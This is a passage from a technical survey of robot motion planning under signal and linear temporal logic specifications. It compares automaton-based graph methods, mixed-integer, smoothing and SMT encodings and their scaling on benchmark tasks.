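On the two-door task, the standard encoding became impractical beyond about 30 time steps, while the new method's solving time hardly changed with up to 90 control points. On the five-door task, the new method found a path and proved it optimal. The fastest earlier time for that task was 49.5 seconds, for a path made of straight segments. The earlier method would still be better for a single plan, since the new method's preparation takes 41 minutes. The preparation is worthwhile when the robot repeats the task from different starting points, because only the start node changes.

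The method plans paths rather than forces. Smooth paths are enough for differentially flat systems, such as quadrotors, because one can compute their inputs from the path. The humanoid's pelvis was fixed in place, and the planner ignored balance and contact with the ground.

A rule that needs an endless loop requires two solves. The first finds a path to an accepting state of a Büchi automaton, and the second finds a loop from there back to the same curve segment. If no loop exists, the program deletes that accepting state and tries again. Constraints in this framework can only link neighbouring nodes, so the program must fix the loop's starting curve in advance. It can therefore miss a loop that starts from a different curve in the same region, and the completeness guarantee needs much stronger assumptions. Kurtz and Lin also use deterministic Büchi automata, in which each label leads to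 exactly one next state. They say that every LTL formula has one, but some, such as "eventually always p", do not. A planner can use a nondeterministic automaton for these formulas because it can choose among the next states.

### The price of the automaton

The automaton's states must record everything about the past that still matters, and each independent yes-or-no fact doubles their number. Tracking whether one key has been fetched takes two states, and tracking five keys takes 32. A robot that must visit 20 sites in any order needs an automaton with 2²⁰ states, or about a million, and the search graph needs a node for each combination of state and region. Finding a shortest path is easy relative to the size of the graph, but this graph is too big to be useful.

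In the worst case, the size of a deterministic automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The five-door formula is far from this worst case, because its automaton only has to record which of the five keys the robot has and whether it has reached the goal. This takes 64 states, plus one for failure. The 32-minute conversion time is therefore due more to the software than to the size of the automaton.

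Time bounds also multiply the number of nodes if the automaton has to count steps. With steps of a tenth of a second, a one-minute deadline takes a counter with 601 values, and in the worst case every combination of region and automaton state needs a copy for each value. Two rules whose windows start at different times can each need a counter, and the counter sizes then multiply.

### A flow through the formula

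*Optimization-based Task and Motion Planning under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) introduced logic network flow, which avoids the automaton by sending the flow through the formula instead of the map. In this network, "and" joins parts in series and "or" joins them in parallel. One unit of flow enters and takes one edge at every "or". Each edge has a list of predicates and the truth value each must have for the flow to pass.

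For the key task over steps 0 to 5, "not doorway until key" becomes six parallel edges, one for each step at which the robot might fetch the key. The edge for step 2 requires that the robot is not in the doorway at steps 0 and 1 and that it is in the key room at step 2. Another set of edges, for the goal, follows these six. The flow passes through one edge from each set, and the predicate variables connect these edges to the robot's motion.

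The number of edges grows in proportion to the number of alternatives. If a robot must visit one of three targets in each of five groups within 50 steps, the network has 5 × 3 × 51 = 765 edges, and a sixth group would add 153. A sixth group would instead double the number of states in a product with an automaton.

The drawback is a looser relaxation. For the key task, the bound is still 3 instead of 4, because half the robot can wait in the key room for two steps and so supply half the flow on two edges. Lin and colleagues prove that their relaxation is at least as tight as the standard one, but not that it is exact, and the solver still has to branch. The method is sound and complete, needs no rounding and can prove that a plan is optimal. It covers STL with linear predicates and any piecewise-affine system, meaning one that follows a different linear model in each region of its state space.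 It can also use the logarithmic encoding.

One of their tests used the target groups on a 16-by-16 grid. The encodings modeled motion as the same flow over time, so any difference in results came from how they encoded the formula. With two groups, the new encoding cut the average relaxation gap from 31% to 10% and halved the median solving time. With five groups, it cut the gap only from 66% to 52%, but the time fell from 540 seconds to 170. In another test, one robot had to reach a place such as a button before another could go somewhere else. With three robots, the new encoding cut the median time from 437 seconds to 56. With six robots, it took 1,664 seconds, while the standard encoding had not proved an optimum after 10,000.

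The original version, which still had the copied variables, outperformed the standard encoding on problems with about 10,000 continuous variables but did worse on larger ones.

### Deadlines without a time grid

Several papers from 2026 extend graphs of convex sets to rules with deadlines. *Signal Temporal Logic Motion Planning via Graphs of Convex Sets* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) avoids counting steps by using a timed automaton, whose clocks run continuously and can be checked or reset when the state changes.

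For the rule "stay out of the doorway until you reach the key, within 10 seconds", the timed automaton has three states. In the first, the robot must stay out of the doorway. It can enter the second only if it is at the key and the clock is between 0 and 10 seconds. In the third, it can go anywhere. Each node of the graph stores the clock's value on arrival as a continuous variable, and each edge adds the time the robot spent in the previous node. These constraints are linear, so the sets remain convex. The time limit appears only as a number in a constraint, so a longer window doesn't make the graph larger.

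Standard translations from STL produce automata that can be exponential in the formula's length multiplied by its largest time constant. Chen and colleagues instead provide small ready-made automata for five patterns: reach, stay, until, reach and stay, and return regularly. Joining patterns with "or" adds their states together, while joining them with "and" multiplies them, so N patterns of up to five states each can produce up to 5ᴺ states. A puzzle with five keys, five doors and a goal joins six three-state patterns, which gives 729 combinations. Their program built this automaton in 0.04 seconds, whereas Kurtz and Lin needed 32 minutes for a similar puzzle without deadlines.

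Adding a rule increases the size of the problem much faster than adding a joint to the robot. With cubic curves, and not counting clocks, a node needs 12 numbers for a point robot in a plane and 124 for a humanoid with 30 joints, about ten times as many. Joining just two more three-state patterns with "and" can multiply the number of nodes by nine.

The ready-made patterns cover only part of STL and exclude most nested rules, such as "whenever you visit a work site, reach the base within 10 seconds". Chen and colleagues designed an automaton by hand for one such rule, which they call the rover task. Under a time limit of 7,200 seconds, they compared their method with one that plans paths of straight segments and with a time-stepped mixed-integer program built on stlpy.

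| Task | Graph of convex sets | Straight segments | Time-stepped program |
|---|---|---|---|
| two stays, one obstacle | 0.39 s | 0.3 s | 0.2 s |
| five keys and doors | 4.5 s | 18.2 s | 3,017 s |
| six keys and doors | 33.1 s | 90.9 s | over the limit |
| rover | 3.9 s | 12.1 s | 866 s |
| one of two targets, three times | 1.9 s | 0.3 s | over the limit |
| recharge, keys and deliveries | 2.8 s | 8.2 s | over the limit |
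| the same delivery task, quadrotor in 3D | 15.7 s | 489 s | not tested |

The new method was slower than both other methods on the simplest task and slower than the straight-segment method on the two-target choices. Its times exclude building the automaton and the graph, which took under 5 seconds in every case. The times for the time-stepped program are not fully comparable, because that program models the robot's inputs and checks the rule only at its samples. Relaxing and rounding also stops at a good path, whereas a mixed-integer solver may spend much of its time proving that its plan is the best. Requiring smoothness increased the time for the quadrotor task from 4.8 to 15.7 seconds.

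The method is sound because every path it returns satisfies the rule and the speed limit at all times. It isn't complete, even with an exact solver, because it only considers paths that the automaton accepts, that stay inside the chosen regions and that fit the chosen type of curve. For instance, the pattern for "return regularly" rejects some valid paths. Rounding can also miss a path that the mixed-integer program would find, although a few draws were enough in all the examples.

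*STL-GCS* (De Carli, Marchesini and Dimarogonas, 2026) turns each deadline into a region that changes over time. Suppose a robot starts 6 metres from its charger and must be within 1 metre of it after 10 seconds. The region could be a disc around the charger whose radius starts at 6 metres and shrinks by half a metre per second. A robot that stays inside the disc will arrive on time. In the combined space of position and time, this shrinking disc is a single convex set, so it can be a node in the graph. Staying inside a given disc is sufficient but not necessary for meeting the deadline, because the disc excludes some valid plans, such as waiting for eight seconds and then sprinting.

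The advantage comes when the robot carries out the plan, because a feedback controller keeps it inside the same shrinking region. Small disturbances or model errors therefore need not break the rule. The other planners in this family return a path for a separate controller to follow. De Carli and colleagues tested their planner on a simulated quadrotor and on a free-flying robot of the kind used to imitate spacecraft.

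Tasks that specify only an order, such as fetching the key before opening the door, need no clocks. *A Framework for Motion Planning with Temporal Logic Precedence Specifications* (2026) uses augmented graphs of convex sets for these tasks. *Motion Planning with Temporal Logic Precedence Specifications in Dynamic Environments* (2026) extends the graph to space and time to handle surroundings that change while the robot moves.

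## Where do exact encodings stop scaling, and what is given up to go further?

Shortest-path planners are fast when a rule fits their patterns or has a small automaton. Other STL rules still need a mixed-integer program, and a program that solves in half a second can become hopeless when the plan gets longer. Han, Verhagen and Tumova (2025), in *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, gave Gurobi up to 600 seconds for each of the four tasks from Kurtz and Lin's comparison, at three horizons:

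| Task | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-target | 0.39 s | 469.5 s | over 600 s |
| Narrow passage | 1.3 s | 82.2 s | over 600 s |
| Many-target | 2.4 s | over 600 s | over 600 s |
| Door puzzle | 3.7 s | over 600 s | over 600 s |

On the two-target task, doubling the horizon multiplied the time by about 1,200, an average increase of a third per extra step. A better encoding, such as Kurtz and Lin's logarithmic one, allows longer plans but doesn't remove the limit.

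### What drives the cost

The horizon is measured in steps, so a 50-second plan has 50 steps of one second or 100 steps of half a second. The finer grid also raises the number of alternatives in a ten-second "eventually" from 11 to 21. Tumova and colleagues attribute the growth in binary variables to the time step, the length of the path and the complexity of the formula. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Smith and Leahy, 2026) reports that these encodings also scale poorly to large environments.

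Predicates joined only by "and" add little solving time. Formulas with many "ors" under an "and" take much longer to solve, because the choices multiply. Suppose a robot must, at every step from 0 to 50, reach a charger within the next 10 steps. The unrolled rule has 51 "ors" with 11 alternatives each, which allows about 10⁵³ selections. Nearly all of them are redundant, since five well-timed visits satisfy every window, but the solver has to branch to eliminate them.

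Each pair of robots must keep its distance at every step, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of robots. Three robots form 3 pairs, 8 form 28 and 32 form 496. With linear predicates, keeping two robots apart is a four-way "or", like avoiding an obstacle, so 8 robots over 20 steps (21 time points) need 588 of these "ors" before any tasks are encoded. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (Eappen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests in which a mixed-integer planner that accounts for collisions timed out on simple tasks with only five robots. In the paper's own tests, one program that assigned goals and planned paths for a whole team worked with 8 robots but took more than 10 minutes with larger teams.

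Nonlinear motion also limits scaling, because the problem stays nonconvex even after the solver has fixed every choice in the formula. For example, a robot that drives forward and steers has a velocity along the x-axis equal to its speed times the cosine of its heading, and this product is not convex. A solver such as SCIP encloses the graph of this product in a convex region and splits the range of headings into smaller and smaller pieces until the enclosure is close enough. These splits multiply the number of cases already created by the choices in the formula.

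### What NP-hardness implies

STL planning is NP-hard even for a trivial system. Let the planner set the state directly, x(t+1) = u(t), with values from −1 to 1. Let x(1) ≥ 1 mean that statement A is true and x(1) ≤ −1 that it is false, and use steps 2 and 3 for B and C in the same way. The condition "A or not B or C" then becomes

x(1) ≥ 1 or x(2) ≤ −1 or x(3) ≥ 1.

Any list of such conditions is an STL formula, so a planner that solved every instance quickly would also solve every satisfiability problem quickly. Nobody has found a way to do that, and most researchers believe none exists.

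The result concerns the worst case over all instances, so it doesn't predict how long a particular plan will take. Tumova and colleagues point out that branch and bound often reaches the global optimum in reasonable time when the motion and predicates are linear or convex. A timeout doesn't prove that an instance is inherently hard, because a different encoding may solve it in seconds. But unless P = NP, every faster method must fail or slow down on some instances, or cover fewer problems.

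### Eight robots

*Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants* (Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani, 2026) reports the clearest recent scaling failure. The paper's robots drive and steer in a plane for 20 steps. Each robot must stay out of a clearance zone until it registers at one of three charging stations, between steps 2 and 8. It must then reach one of the goals within 12 steps, and there are as many goals as robots. All robots must avoid an obstacle and stay 0.65 units apart.

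In a team of 8 robots, each robot has 2,016 ways to do its task, from 7 possible registration times, 3 stations, 12 delays and 8 goals. The team has 2,016⁸ combinations, about 2.7 × 10²⁶. A team of 3 robots has 432 million.

The mixed-integer program used binary variables only for disjunctions. SCIP ran ten times for each team size, with different random seeds and a limit of 10,000 seconds, and stopped at the first valid plan.

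| Robots | SCIP runs that found a plan | SCIP, mean time of those runs | Ranked search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 132 s | 16.9 s |
| 4 | 10 of 10 | 563 s | 13.1 s |
| 5 | 9 of 10 | 1,301 s | 64.6 s |
| 6 | 3 of 10 | 2,098 s | 42.2 s |
| 7 | 2 of 10 | 6,492 s | 75.8 s |
| 8 | 1 of 10 | 5,046 s | 134.5 s |

The means leave out the failed runs, so they understate the slowdown. Doubling the time limit for one of the 8-robot runs did not produce a plan.

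### Trying one way at a time

The last column is for Kordabad and colleagues' own method, which has no binary variables. It relies on the fact that a plan obeys a formula if and only if it achieves at least one of the ways to satisfy it. They call each way an implicant, meaning a set of predicates at particular steps that together make the formula true. For "always, from 0 to 1, eventually, from 0 to 2 later, at A", unrolling gives

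(A at 0, 1 or 2) and (A at 1, 2 or 3).

Choosing one step from each bracket gives nine selections, but only three are needed: being at A at step 1, at step 2, or at both steps 0 and 3. Every other selection includes one of these.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Solve one problem with a smooth approximation of robustness to get a reference path, which may break the rule.
2. Score each implicant by its worst predicate margin along that path.
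3. Take the implicant with the highest score, impose its predicates as ordinary constraints with a small margin, and solve the resulting nonlinear program.
4. If this fails, move on to the next implicant.

The method doesn't need to list all 10²⁶ implicants. When the choices are separate, as they are for different robots, it can keep a short ranked list for each and combine them as needed. The number of implicants doesn't affect the size of each nonlinear program, but it may affect how many of these programs the method has to solve.

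The ranking was good but not perfect. In five of ten variations of the 8-robot problem, with starts and goals moved slightly, the program ranked first had no solution. Across all ten, the search needed at most 6 programs and 223 seconds.

Kordabad and colleagues prove that the method is sound, and complete relative to the nonlinear solver, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists, provided the solver finds a solution to every fixed-choice program that has one. For linear motion and linear predicates, each fixed-choice program has a convex feasible region, so this condition holds up to numerical tolerance. It may not hold for steering robots, because the paper's solver, IPOPT, searches locally and can miss a solution. The algorithm then moves on and may never find the plan.

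The method also has no practical way to show that no plan exists, because it would have to try every implicant. At a million per second, 2.7 × 10²⁶ of them would take nearly nine trillion years. Branch and bound, by contrast, can discard a huge group of cases with a single relaxation. The search also doesn't prove that its plan is the best, although its plans did have lower objective values than SCIP's first valid ones.

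The comparison somewhat favours the ranked search, because it skips choices that the geometry rules out, such as goals too far away to reach in time, and leaves choices in which two robots share a goal until last. A general-purpose solver probably has to work these things out during its search. Still, SCIP had nearly 75 times as long on the largest problem and usually found no solution.

### Smoothing the rule

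An older approach leaves the formula in one piece and makes its robustness smooth, so that a gradient-based solver can improve the plan step by step. The usual replacement for the minimum of a₁ to aₘ is

−(1/k) log(e^(−k a₁) + … + e^(−k aₘ)),

where a larger k gives a closer approximation. The result is always below the true minimum. If a robot keeps 0.3 metres clear of an obstacle at all 50 steps and k = 10, the formula gives 0.3 − log(50)/10 ≈ −0.09, so the solver rejects a perfectly good plan. With k = 100 the value is 0.26, but large exponents cause numerical trouble. Han and colleagues prove that this kind of error can't be eliminated in general.

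They replace the approximation with an exact condition. The largest of several margins ρ₁ to ρₘ is at least zero if and only if there are non-negative weights λ₁ to λₘ, adding up to 1, with

λ₁ρ₁ + … + λₘρₘ ≥ 0.

An average can't exceed its largest member, so the constraint is still correct with fractional weights. In the tank, weights of one third would require the average of the three levels to be at least 2 metres, which is only possible if at least one of them is. However, the weights and margins are both decision variables, and their products make the problem nonconvex.

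Kordabad and colleagues show what can go wrong with a single number. The planner chooses u between −1 and 1 and wants u² to be small. The rule is to land in goal 1, from 1.5 to 2.5, or goal 2, from −1.5 to −0.5. Goal 1 is out of reach and the best plan is u = −0.5. The margins are

ρ₁ = ¼ − (u − 2)² and ρ₂ = ¼ − (u + 1)².

At u = 0.7, ρ₁ is −1.44 and ρ₂ is −2.64, so goal 1 looks closer. A local solver that starts there can shift all the weight to goal 1, move to u = 1 and stop, even though ρ₁ is still −0.75. Starting with all the weight on goal 2 doesn't prevent this, because the solver can move the weight back. The ranked search also tries goal 1 first from this start, but it finds goal 1's program infeasible and goes on to goal 2. Similarly, in a three-robot test where one charging station lay inside the clearance zone, the exact reformulation steered the middle robot towards that station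 from both starting plans tested.

In another exact version, "and" holds if and only if the sum of its parts' squared violations is zero, and "or" holds if and only if their product is zero. Uzun and Açıkmeşe use a smooth function built on this idea, which spreads the gradient over many steps instead of one, but the result still depends on the starting point. In the example above, the product of the two violations is largest at u = 0.5, so a gradient step from 0.7 again leads to u = 1.

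These methods work well when they start from a good initial solution. Han and colleagues started from the mixed-integer solution for 25 steps, stretched to a longer horizon. On the 50-step two-target task, their solver took 5.1 seconds and came within 1% of the true optimum, which Gurobi needed 469.5 seconds to find. The 5.1 seconds exclude the time spent computing the 25-step plan, which had already settled most of the choices. On a task with nonlinear motion, the solver failed from 19 of 100 random starting points.

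### Solving a series of convex problems

The convex-concave procedure, which *Signal Temporal Logic Meets Convex-Concave Programming* (2023) applies to STL, keeps the convex parts of a problem and replaces the rest with linear bounds around the previous plan. Suppose the tank must reach 2 metres at some step from 1 to 3, and the previous plan had levels of 1, 1.6 and 1.9. The largest margin is at step 3, so the next round requires x(3) ≥ 2. Every plan that meets this constraint obeys the rule, but the choice of step 3 came from the previous plan. If another rule makes step 2 the better choice, the procedure may never switch to it.

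In *STLCCP*, Takayama, Hashimoto and Ohtsuka (2023) use the structure of the formula to linearise as little as possible. If the dynamics and predicates are linear, only the "or" and "eventually" parts need linearising, and each iteration is a convex quadratic program. On their benchmarks, they report high robustness whatever the starting guess, which is encouraging but not a guarantee.

Successive convexification also linearises the motion, so it suits spacecraft and drones. *Graph-Based Convexification of Nested Signal Temporal Logic Constraints for Trajectory Optimization* (Claudet, Martire and colleagues, 2023) adds a variable that tracks the best margin so far. For "eventually", the variable's next value is the larger of its current value and the new margin, and its final value must be at least zero. The paper tests this on two satellite guidance problems. Like the convex-concave procedure,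 successive convexification converges at best to a local optimum, and its failure to find a plan doesn't show that none exists.

### Learned planners

A learned planner moves most of the computation to training. Eappen and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 10,000 single-robot paths from stlpy's mixed-integer planner. The model turns random noise into a path in many small steps, and when it plans for a team, the gradient of the formula's robustness steers each step. The program then checks each path's exact robustness and tries again if it is too low, up to 40 times.

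With 32 robots, the learned planner took about a second, and at least 84% of its runs succeeded, meaning every robot did its task without a collision. The average success rate was 64% when stlpy planned for each robot separately and a collision-avoidance controller was used to keep them apart. Most of the failures there were collisions, which the separate plans had ignored. With 128 robots on a larger map, only 42% of the learned planner's runs were free of collisions, compared with 95% with 32 robots.

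The check covers only the plan, not its execution. The timing is also looser than in ordinary STL, because a robot satisfies its formula if it passes through suitable states in the right order, even if late. Robots took 1.3 to 1.9 times as long as a single robot with no others in its way. This looser timing may be fine in a warehouse, but it doesn't guarantee that a robot meets a deadline set in seconds.

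### Between the steps

The violations between samples that Malik described in detail were only a few millimetres, but such violations can be much larger. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor at 2 metres per second and the plan has one step per second. A wall fills the corridor from 2.8 to 3.3 metres. The planned positions are 0, 2, 4 and 6 metres, all outside the wall. The sampled rule "always stay out of the wall" therefore holds with a robustness of 0.7 metres, although the robot would have to drive through the wall.

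The simplest remedy is to keep every sampled position a fixed margin away from the wall. At 2 metres per second, the robot is never more than 1 metre from its nearest sampled position, so a margin of 1 metre rules out the crossing. But the margin also rules out any doorway narrower than 2 metres, so the planner can miss valid plans. Halving the time step halves the margin but doubles the number of steps, which brings back the scaling problem. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses a margin of this kind, enforcing a tightened version of the formula at selected times.

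In a mixed-integer program, a better fix is to require each pair of consecutive samples to lie on the same side of the wall. A straight path between them stays on that side. If the robot accelerates, it can stray from the straight line by at most aΔ²/8, where a is the acceleration limit and Δ the time step. With a = 1 m/s² and Δ = 0.2 s, this is 5 mm, exactly the violation in Malik's example, so a margin of that size is enough.

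Gradient-based methods can check more points without adding variables for them. Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026), in *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, planned a 10.8-second quadrotor flight that had to stay below 5 metres per second until it reached a charging station. The optimiser chose states and inputs at only 5 moments, but it enforced the rule at all 41 points in the motion simulation. The solver took about 16 milliseconds. The points are 0.27 seconds apart, so a quadrotor at 5 metres per second moves 1.3 metres between checks and could pass through a thin obstacle. A finer simulation reduces that gap with little extra computation.

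In their successive convexification paper, Uzun and Açıkmeşe instead add up the squared violation over the whole flight as an extra state of the system. For "always", this total is zero only if the path never breaks the rule. In practice the solver accepts a total slightly above zero, so it can miss small violations. Cutting 1 centimetre into an obstacle for a tenth of a second adds at most 0.00001, so the planner still needs a small margin.

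## Do SMT solvers or constraint programming handle these problems better?

Neither SMT solvers nor constraint programming is always better than mixed-integer programming. Both can keep the problem exact, whereas smoothing, local search and learned planners gain speed by giving up some guarantee. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical formula can be true when its basic statements belong to a theory such as linear arithmetic. In published comparisons, SMT solvers have ranged from a hundred times faster than mixed-integer solvers to more than a thousand times slower. Constraint programming removes impossible values from each variable's list of allowed values and searches over what remains. Researchers have hardly tried it on temporal logic.

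### Three solvers on one tank

The small tank example from the STL translation shows how each method works. The water level must reach 2 metres at step 1, 2 or 3, and the final level should be as low as possible. The pump adds at most 1 metre per step, and the level limit is 2.5 metres.

A mixed-integer solver starts from the relaxation's bound, which is 2/3 with M = 2. If it first branches on a₃, setting a₃ = 1 gives a plan with a final level of 2. With a₃ = 0, the relaxation sets a₁ and a₂ to one half and the bound is 1, so a better plan might still exist, and the solver branches on a₂. With a₂ = 1, the cost is 2, which is no improvement. With a₂ = 0, the level would have to reach 2 metres at step 1, which is impossible with this pump. After five relaxations, the solver has proved that 2 is the optimum.

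An SMT solver needs neither M nor a relaxation. It treats "x(1) ≥ 2", "x(2) ≥ 2" and "x(3) ≥ 2" as true-or-false statements, and a SAT solver inside it picks truth values that satisfy the rule. Suppose it first picks x(1) ≥ 2. An arithmetic solver checks this against the tank's equations and finds a contradiction, because the pump adds at most 1 metre in the first step. The SAT solver then adds "x(1) ≥ 2 is false" as a learned clause, which applies for the rest of the search. Its next choice, x(2) ≥ 2, works and gives the levels 0, 1, 2 and 2. To look for a better plan, the solver adds the condition that the final level is below 2. This rules out x(3) ≥ 2 directly, and it rules out x(2) ≥ 2 because the level never falls. No option remains, so 2 is the lowest possible final level.

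For constraint programming, suppose the pump adds either 0 or 1 metre per step. The possible levels are then 0 or 1 at step 1, and 0, 1 or 2 at steps 2 and 3. The level cannot be 2 at step 1, so the solver rules out that option without guessing. To look for a final level of at most 1, it removes 2 from the possible levels at step 3. The level never falls, so it also removes 2 at step 2. No options remain, which proves the optimum without any search. This removal of values is called propagation.

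CP-SAT, a solver in Google's free OR-Tools library, combines all three ideas. As *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) explains, it passes the results of propagation to a SAT solver as clauses, which is called lazy clause generation, and uses linear relaxations to bound the objective. Its variables must be whole numbers. This is a minor limitation for the tank, whose level could be a whole number of centimetres from 0 to 250. It is a bigger problem for a robot with velocity and acceleration, because the equations of motion contain fractions, and rounded positions satisfy them only for certain accelerations.

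### Which structure suits which solver

Clause learning handles long chains of logic better than a linear relaxation does. Suppose a task needs one of two tools, each tool is in one of two cupboards, each cupboard needs one of two keys, and so on. The relaxation can split each choice evenly, so after five levels each option has a value of 1/32. A big-M constraint with M = 10 metres then allows a violation of 9.7 metres and adds almost nothing to the bound. A SAT solver sets each choice to true or false, and when one fails, it learns a clause that rules out every other plan that would fail for the same reason.

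Relaxations work better than SMT solving for totals that add up over many choices. Suppose a robot must visit ten sites, each by a short route of length 3 or a long one of length 4, and the engineer wants to know whether the total length can be below 30. The relaxation shows at once that it cannot, because any mixture of the two routes has length at least 3. If an SMT solver is given the lengths only as consequences of the route choices, it may try ten short routes, whose total length is exactly 30. The contradiction involves all ten choices, so the learned clause rules out only one of the 1,024 combinations. The engineer can help by adding the constraint that each route has length at least 3, but such constraints are harder to find in real problems.

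Constraint programming has the advantage on problems with shared resources and whole-number times. If three robots each need the same charger for 4 steps and all must finish within 10 steps, no schedule exists, because they need 12 steps in total. Any two would fit, so a solver that compares them in pairs has to try the possible orders. Propagation for CP-SAT's NoOverlap constraint includes a check on the total time needed. A mixed-integer solver can detect the problem too, but only with a tight encoding, such as the summed constraints for stays of several steps. In the standard encoding, the relaxation spreads each robot's charging over all the possible starting times and shows no conflict.

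### Robots on a graph

Smith and Leahy compared Z3, Microsoft's free SMT solver, with Gurobi and SCIP on random tasks for teams of robots. The robots move between places on a graph, and each edge takes a whole number of time steps to cross. A typical task might require a robot with an infrared sensor to spend 2 steps in a green region within the first 5, and a robot with a camera to spend 3 steps in a blue region in every 10-step window for 100 steps. The specification language is a fragment of STL without "not" and "until". The solvers maximise robustness, which is the number of robots a region has beyond the number required.

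The two approaches use different encodings as well as different solvers. The mixed-integer program, from earlier work by Leahy and others, tracks how many robots of each type travel along each edge. The SMT encoding gives every robot its own position at every step, with a special value for "in transit". It expresses motion as implications, such as "if the robot is at place 3 at step 10, it is next at place 5 at step 14 or at place 7 at step 12". It leaves out places that do not matter for the task and uses the shortest travel times between the others.

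The 720 runs on a laptop gave these results:

| Solver | Solved, plan exists | Solved, no plan exists | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 138 | 541 | 41 |
| Gurobi | 154 | 541 | 25 |
| SCIP | 102 | 369 | 249 |

Gurobi solved 695 instances, Z3 679 and SCIP 471. Z3 was 50% to 96% faster than SCIP, depending on the number of robots and the horizon, but Gurobi was generally faster than Z3. Three quarters of the instances had no solution, so the totals mostly measure how well the solvers prove that a task is impossible. Z3 matched Gurobi on those. Of the other 179 instances, Gurobi solved 86% and Z3 77%, so the totals overstate Z3's performance relative to Gurobi for applications where most tasks are feasible.

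Z3 did better relative to both alternatives as the horizon grew and worse as the number of robots grew. More robots hurt Z3 because identical robots can swap roles. Five robots can do so in 120 ways, which the SMT encoding represents as different plans and the mixed-integer encoding represents as one. Smith and Leahy attribute the horizon effect to the growing number of binary variables in the mixed-integer program. This can't be the whole explanation, because the SMT encoding also gains variables with each extra step. The SMT encoding's implications may be easier for the solver to follow over long horizons.

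They also tested replanning by deleting one edge that the first plan had used. Z3 usually found a new plan in less than half its original solving time, because it can reuse clauses and partial results. Gurobi and SCIP had some extreme outliers. These figures compare each solver with its own first run, so they do not show which solver replans fastest.

All of this concerns discrete motion on a graph, and Smith and Leahy leave other kinds to future work. One way to extend such methods is to precompute a library of short movements and let the solver choose among them, as *Compositional Synthesis of Multi Robot Motion Plans via SMT Solving* does for teams of robots.

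### Continuous motion

Smith and Leahy write that nobody had used SMT to plan from STL before. But a few months earlier, Paul and colleagues had compared Z3 with Gurobi on an extension of STL for drones with continuous positions and linear motion. Teams of 7 to 12 drones had to find emergencies, report them and bring people to a rescue centre. When any valid plan would do, Z3 took 0.66 to 16.5 seconds and Gurobi took 69 to 1,480 seconds, so Z3 was roughly 70 to 200 times faster.

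The mixed-integer program was also much larger, with 225,000 variables on the hardest task against 58,200 for the SMT version. Paul and colleagues used the two-sided big-M encoding, so a leaner encoding might have narrowed the gap. In a second test, with a firefighter and a medic on a small grid, running times differed by at most a factor of two, and Gurobi was slightly faster on the smallest grid. Their SMT version also cannot minimise an objective. Gurobi can, but when given one it reached its time limit in every search-and-rescue setting and returned the best plan it had found.

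In *Optimization-Based Model Checking and Trace Synthesis for Complex STL Specifications*, Sato, An and colleagues (2024) found the opposite. They generate example drives that show engineers what a traffic rule means, such as two cars coming dangerously close and staying close for a second. Their Gurobi-based mixed-integer tool produced examples for three rules in 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, while STLmc, an SMT-based tool, exceeded its 600-second limit on all three.

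The cars' motion explains much of this reversal. Both tools let the solver choose when conditions change, so the distance a car travels is a product of two unknowns, time and speed. STLmc has to handle these products, whereas the mixed-integer tool approximates them with binary variables and so solves an easier problem. On a robot whose motion involves no such products, each tool was faster on one of the two rules. STLmc took 16.5 seconds on the first and 10 on the second, while the mixed-integer tool took 32.5 and 2.1. The encoding also mattered. An older mixed-integer tool with fixed time steps took 14.3 seconds on the one driving rule it could handle, while the new one took 0.3 seconds.

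### Combining a SAT solver with convex optimisation

General SMT solvers perform poorly when a problem has many continuous variables. *SMC* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2018) therefore pairs a SAT solver with a convex optimiser, a method called satisfiability modulo convex programming. The SAT solver handles all the logic and proposes a complete set of choices. The convex optimiser then looks for a trajectory that fits them. If none exists, it returns a small set of constraints that contradict each other, and the SAT solver never imposes that set again.

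As in the one-sided encoding, each convex constraint may appear only in the form "if b is true, the constraint holds", so STL formulas in positive normal form with linear predicates qualify. The method is faster when the contradictions are smaller. Suppose a robot plans 20 moves between regions, with four choices each time, and the optimiser finds that the robot cannot make the first three moves in time. Blocking those three moves rules out all 4¹⁷ (about 17 billion) paths that begin with them, whereas blocking only the full 20-move path would leave the SAT solver to try the others one by one. For problems of this type, the optimiser can find the shortest impossible beginning by solving a single convex program.

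Shoukry and colleagues compared their solver, which combines Z3 and the commercial optimiser CPLEX, with each of the two on its own. On random problems with 100 continuous variables, CPLEX was faster up to about 15,000 logical constraints. Beyond that, the combined solver was faster by four to five orders of magnitude. But they built these problems so that the SAT solver's first proposal would always work, which makes them mainly a test of SAT solving. In a more realistic test, a quadrotor with 14 state variables flew between random obstacles. The combined solver was again faster than CPLEX, and the difference grew as the course got longer. Z3 alone did not finish within 15 minutes.

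Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues applied the method to temporal logic in an earlier paper, *Linear Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Teams of Underactuated Robots* (2017). They used the lasso encoding of Biere and colleagues for the logic and linear equations for the motion. For a single robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, the method took 3 seconds with 4 state variables and 76 seconds with 20. Z3 alone did not finish within an hour in any case.

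Problems with teams of robots were harder. The table shows times for robots with 4 state variables each. In the simpler task, the robots must reach their goals without colliding. Under the patrol rule, the whole team must repeatedly meet in one region, and each half must also repeatedly meet in its own region.

| Robots | Reach goals | Patrol rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 s | 19 s |
| 3 | 0.7 s | 106 s |
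| 4 | 1.0 s | 444 s |
| 5 | 5.8 s | 1,335 s |
| 6 | 26 s | timed out |
| 7 | 143 s | timed out |
| 8 | 1,230 s | timed out |

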